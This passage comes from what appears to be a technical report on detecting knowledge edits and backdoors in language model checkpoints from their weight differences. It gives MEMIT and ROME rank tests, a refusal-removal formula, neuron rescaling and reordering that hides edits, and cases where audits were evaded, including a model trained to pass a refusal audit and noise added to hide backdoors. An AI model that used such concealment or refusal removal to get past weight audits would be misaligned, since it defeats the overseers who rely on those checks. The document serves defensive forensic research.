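| 4 | 0.21 | 1.022 | 0 | 288 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.007 | 0 | 300 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0 | 300 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 1.008 | 0 | 300 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.028 | 0 | 300 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

Only the MLP output projections in five consecutive layers differ from the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many other matrices too. The norm ratios are so close to 1 that they would have attracted little attention on their own.

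To count the singular values, the examiner needs to know how large the noise can be. In a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, the largest singular value of random noise is about 2.4 percent of the noise's norm. For bfloat16 rounding, this largest value is about 0.00004 times the norm of the base matrix. The 288 singular values in layer 4 have a root mean square of 0.012 times the base matrix's norm, about 300 times the largest singular value from rounding.

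The rank of the difference cannot exceed the number of facts, so a MEMIT user must have written at least 300 facts. The count could be lower in layer 4 because the user wrote the facts in a series and some of them share a subject, and therefore a key in the lowest edited layer. A single batch of 300 facts about 288 subjects would leave at most 288 directions in every layer.

Layers 4 to 8 are also the usual MEMIT setting for Llama-3-8B. However, *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) used layers 7 to 11 for MEMIT in the same model and layer 9 for ROME, so an unfamiliar range doesn't rule out editing. A block of neighboring layers in which only the output projections differ is better evidence of editing than the exact layer numbers.

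### Looking for the edited subjects

MEMIT's update formula suggests a more direct test, which is to multiply the weight difference by $C$. Every row of a plain MEMIT update is a combination of the vectors $C^{-1}k_i$, where $k_i$ are the keys of the edited subjects, so the multiplied rows are combinations of the keys themselves. For example, if $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and there is a single key $k = (1, 1)$, each row of the difference is a multiple of $(0.25, 1)$. Multiplying the row $(0.5, 2)$ by $C$ gives $(2, 2)$, which is a multiple of the key.

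The examiner could estimate $C$ from ordinary text, compute keys for a list of candidate subjects on the base model, and measure how much of each key lies in the space spanned by these rows. With 300 facts, a random direction would have about 2 percent of its squared length in that space, while an edited subject's key would have nearly all of it. Real keys resemble one another more than random directions do, so the share for unedited subjects would probably be above 2 percent.

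This test should work best in the lowest edited layer, where the keys stay fixed. It stops working beyond 4,096 facts because the difference can then have full rank. AlphaEdit and REVIVE filter their updates, which would also disturb the relation the test relies on. The test is a prediction from the formula, but the examiner could check a positive result by asking both models about the subjects it identified. Changed answers would be much stronger evidence of editing than any pattern in the weights.

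### What ability tests add

The examination ends with tests of general ability on both models. A clear decline would be consistent with heavy editing, but normal scores do not rule it out. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that MEMIT edits raised GPT2-XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 17.80 to 17.90, although they moved its output probabilities away from the original model's.

In a more extreme case, Tanveer changed about 0.0002 percent of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters, which made the model produce a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model still ranked the same next token first at every position tested.

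What an examiner can learn from each mark depends on the number of edits:

| Mark | One edit | Hundreds of edits | Thousands of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices that differ from the base | Only those the editor changed, unless rounding erased the edit | Same | Same |
| Rank of the weight difference | One in each edited layer, apart from rounding | A lower limit on the number of facts | Can reach the maximum, as with ordinary training |
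| Norm ratio | Usually close to 1 | Depends on the batch size and the editor | Often very high, but can stay below 2 with protected editors |
| General abilities | Usually unchanged | Often unchanged, but can collapse after single-fact updates | Usually collapse in a plain MEMIT series, but can survive one large batch or protected editing |

Collapse is a late sign of editing, since the weights differ from the base model's after the first edit. In the MEMIT series by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's abilities held steady for about 1,000 edits, and by then the weight differences could already have had a rank in the hundreds. Collapse also doesn't prove that a model was edited, because a corrupted file, faulty quantization or a failed merge of two models can also make a model repeat itself or answer at chance level.

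### Other causes of the same marks

Ordinary training also enlarges weight matrices, in both the attention and the MLP blocks. Gupta and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7B after the continued pretraining and full fine-tuning described earlier, and also after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to a matrix. They believe this growth did no harm because the matrices grew together. Their evidence comes from one model trained on programming data, so it does not show how large the increases usually are.

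The distribution of weight growth therefore distinguishes editing from typical training better than growth alone does. But people can also train only a few matrices, and Gupta and colleagues found that norms rose in this case too. Training only the output projections in layers 4 to 8 would produce the same pattern across layers as MEMIT.

The directions of the changes could then help distinguish MEMIT from fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent changes $W$ by adding products of an output vector and a key $k$, so each row of the change is a combination of keys. MEMIT's rows are combinations of $C^{-1}k$. In the earlier example, gradient descent would add multiples of $(1, 1)$ to the rows, while MEMIT would add multiples of $(0.25, 1)$. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers that rescale each entry separately, which makes this difference harder to see. Fine-tuning also usually trains on many tokens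 in each text, not just the last token of a subject, so the rank of its changes tends to rise quickly.

LoRA can look even more like a batch of edits because it also limits the rank of the weight change. A rank-16 adapter merged into five output projections leaves a difference of rank at most 16 in each, just as 16 MEMIT edits would. If the same rank appears in the attention matrices of every layer, LoRA is the more likely explanation.

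Removing a model's refusals leaves yet another low-rank pattern. The basic method finds a direction $r$ of length 1 in the residual stream associated with refusing, and removes it from what a matrix can write:

$$W' = W - r r^T W, \qquad \|W'\|^2 = \|W\|^2 - \|r^T W\|^2$$

The difference has rank one, like a single ROME edit. But the norm falls instead of rising, and the same output direction $r$ appears in the attention and MLP output matrices of many layers.

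Merging models can hide or imitate edits. Averaging an edited model equally with its base halves every weight difference but leaves its rank and position unchanged. Averaging the edited model with a fine-tuned one adds changes in other matrices, so the edited layers stand out less. A merge that takes different layers from different models can create sudden steps between neighboring layers even if none of those models was edited.

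### Rescaling without changing the model's behavior

A publisher can also alter the weights in ways that have no effect on the model's answers. The MLP block in a Llama model computes

$$m = W\left[\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the rescaled input and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Multiplying $W_{up}$ by 8 and dividing $W$ by 8 leaves $m$ unchanged, and bfloat16 normally stores both results without any new rounding error. If edits had raised the norm ratio of $W$ to 8, this would bring it back to 1 and give $W_{up}$ a ratio of 8 instead.

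The publisher can do the same for each neuron separately, or reorder the neurons. Reordering doesn't change the norm or singular values of $W$, but its entries no longer line up with those of the base matrix. If entries in the same position have become unrelated, the relative difference is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, even though the model behaves as before.

An examiner who has the base model can undo the reordering and rescaling of neurons. MEMIT doesn't change $W_{gate}$ or $W_{up}$, so each neuron's row in $W_{gate}$ identifies it even after reordering, and the ratio between its old and new rows in $W_{up}$ gives the scale. Reversing both changes in $W$ exposes any edits that remain. Without the base model, the examiner can multiply the norm of a neuron's row in $W_{up}$ by the norm of its column in $W$, since rescaling doesn't change this product.

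### Examining a checkpoint without the base

Without a trustworthy base, an examiner can still compare each matrix with the same type of matrix in neighboring layers. A norm ten times as large would stand out, but the changes in the illustrative table would not if unedited layers normally differ by a few percent. The examiner can also check how evenly the weight is spread over a matrix, because this evenness fell in GPT-J even with REVIVE. Its normal level may differ between models, so neighboring layers are again the natural comparison.

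*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) gives this approach some support. It tested models that process images and text, some of which had hidden backdoors, which are behaviors that a particular input switches on. An AI agent inspected the weights without running the models or seeing a clean copy, and it flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. The backdoored models had unusual norms and low-rank changes in a few layers, while the norms of clean models varied smoothly from layer to layer. The agent also found changes directed at particular output words, so norms alone may not have been enough to detect the backdoors.

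Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on knowledge editing in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They first measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rows in a matrix to test whether single ROME edits, which add multiples of one vector to all the rows, make the rows more alike.

In GPT2-XL, this average was 0.00009 before editing and between about 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the kind of fact. It also rose clearly in GPT-J, but not in Llama-3-8B. In both GPT models, more than 80 percent of the rows moved in the same direction along the added vector, while in Llama-3-8B the rows split about evenly between the two directions.

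If each row is given a sign of +1 or −1 for the direction in which it moves, the average product of the signs over all pairs is nearly the square of the average sign. When 80 percent of the rows move one way, the average sign is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. With an even split, both are zero, so the increases in similarity between some rows cancel the decreases between others. Averaging the squared cosines would avoid this cancellation.

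Youssef and colleagues also tested whether edits make a model depend more on the largest singular components of a matrix. They compared the full matrix with 15 versions that lacked the top 1 to 15 components. Each version continued the same 100 passages from Wikipedia by five tokens, and the team counted the distinct continuations for each passage:

| Model | Unedited matrix | After one ROME edit |
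|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.36 | 1.84 |

Removing components changed the text more often in edited models, even though the passages were unrelated to the edited facts. The gap was less than half as large in Llama-3-8B, where the edit was also less concentrated in the top component. These averages do not show how many individual checkpoints a threshold would classify correctly.

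### Why mass edits are harder to isolate

Removing the top components can also reverse an edit. With single ROME edits to GPT2-XL, removing just one component restored the original next token in 87 percent of cases. For mass edits, Youssef and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts with MEMIT, either in one batch or in ten updates of 100, and searched for the number of components whose removal restored the most answers:

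| Model | One batch: answers restored | Components removed | Series: answers restored | Components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 59% | 105 | 59% | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 1,065 | 49% | 565 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 490 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT2-XL | Not tested | Not tested | 81% | 750 |

The edits were therefore spread over far more components than a single ROME edit. In GPT2-XL, the best result required removing almost half of the matrix's 1,600 components. An examiner looking only for one or two unusually large singular values could miss these models.

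In GPT-J, the results were similar whether the edits were applied in a batch or in a series, so this test would not show which method someone had used. It also would not show how many facts were written, because the best number of components to remove ranged from 105 to 1,065 across models that had all received the same 1,000 facts.

Even with fewer edits, the traces of different facts overlap. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CounterFact facts into language models, then tried to reverse 50 of them by weakening selected entries of the top singular vectors. With MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL, 82 percent of the targeted answers returned to the original and 84 percent of the other edits stayed the same. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 59 and 55 percent. Using the method also requires knowing which facts to reverse.

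Youssef and colleagues can sometimes recover the new answer of a single edit from the weights. They train part of the model on hundreds of edited matrices with known answers, then give it a matrix whose edit is unknown. The method identified the answer for 91 percent of MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5-7B and 66 percent in Mistral-7B, but for less than 3 percent of AlphaEdit edits. These tests concern one edit at a time, and the examiner must already know which matrices to inspect.

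Other detectors begin with a list of suspicious facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's internal vectors and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. It left to future work whether a model contains any edits at all.

### False alarms and misses in related tests

The closest tested counterpart to a search for mass edits is Hurtado's audit of models with their refusals removed. One of its two measures is the share of a weight difference's squared norm that lies in its largest singular value:

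$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Hurtado averages this share over the attention and MLP output matrices in the middle layers. This approach builds on *Watch the Weights* (2025), which introduced a way to monitor fine-tuned models through their weight differences without access to the training data.

The test set contained 57 models altered to remove refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and similar models. On model families not used to set the threshold, $E_1$ detected 72 percent of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a measure of how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests raised the detection rate to 90 percent without changing the false alarm rate.

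These rates do not apply to mass editing. A thousand updates of equal strength could give an $E_1$ as low as 0.001 or above 0.9, depending on how much they overlap, so the same number of facts could look either harmless or extreme. Some of MEMIT's layers might also lie outside the middle of the network.

Differences in training can also cause false alarms. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a backdoor's trigger phrase by measuring how strongly a weight difference acts on each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the vocabulary similarly (correlation 0.78), so Khilar compares each suspect fine-tune with several clean ones to find what is unusual about it.

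When the clean models tested came from a different training recipe, the method wrongly flagged two of six. After every weight difference was rescaled to the same typical norm, the method flagged neither and still caught every backdoor. The size of a difference can therefore reflect the training settings. Anyone looking for mass edits in a fine-tuned model would also need clean fine-tunes for comparison, and should compare the pattern across layers as well as the total size.

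*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a detector that looks for backdoors in rarely active neurons without comparing the checkpoint to a base or clean copy. It relies partly on the lengths of each neuron's weight vectors in the last MLP layer. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones.

Even this false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large search. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints contained such edits, the detector would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 958 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged checkpoints would be edited.

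Some detectors avoid false positives by giving no firm verdict on many models. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without a base model, identified four of five backdoored models. It rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label could not separate backdoored models from clean ones. In *Lazare, veni foras*, an AI auditor based on the Astra model likewise reached no verdict on nearly every clean checkpoint.

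A publisher who knows the detector can also work around it. Hurtado trained a model to pass the audit, which lowered its $E_1$ to 0.29, but the model still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. Khilar added random noise of a normal size to otherwise unchanged layers, and all eight backdoors tested kept working. Similar noise could hide a small step between edited and unedited layers from an examiner without the base model. An examiner with the base would find noise in every matrix, which would disprove the claim that the checkpoint is unmodified.
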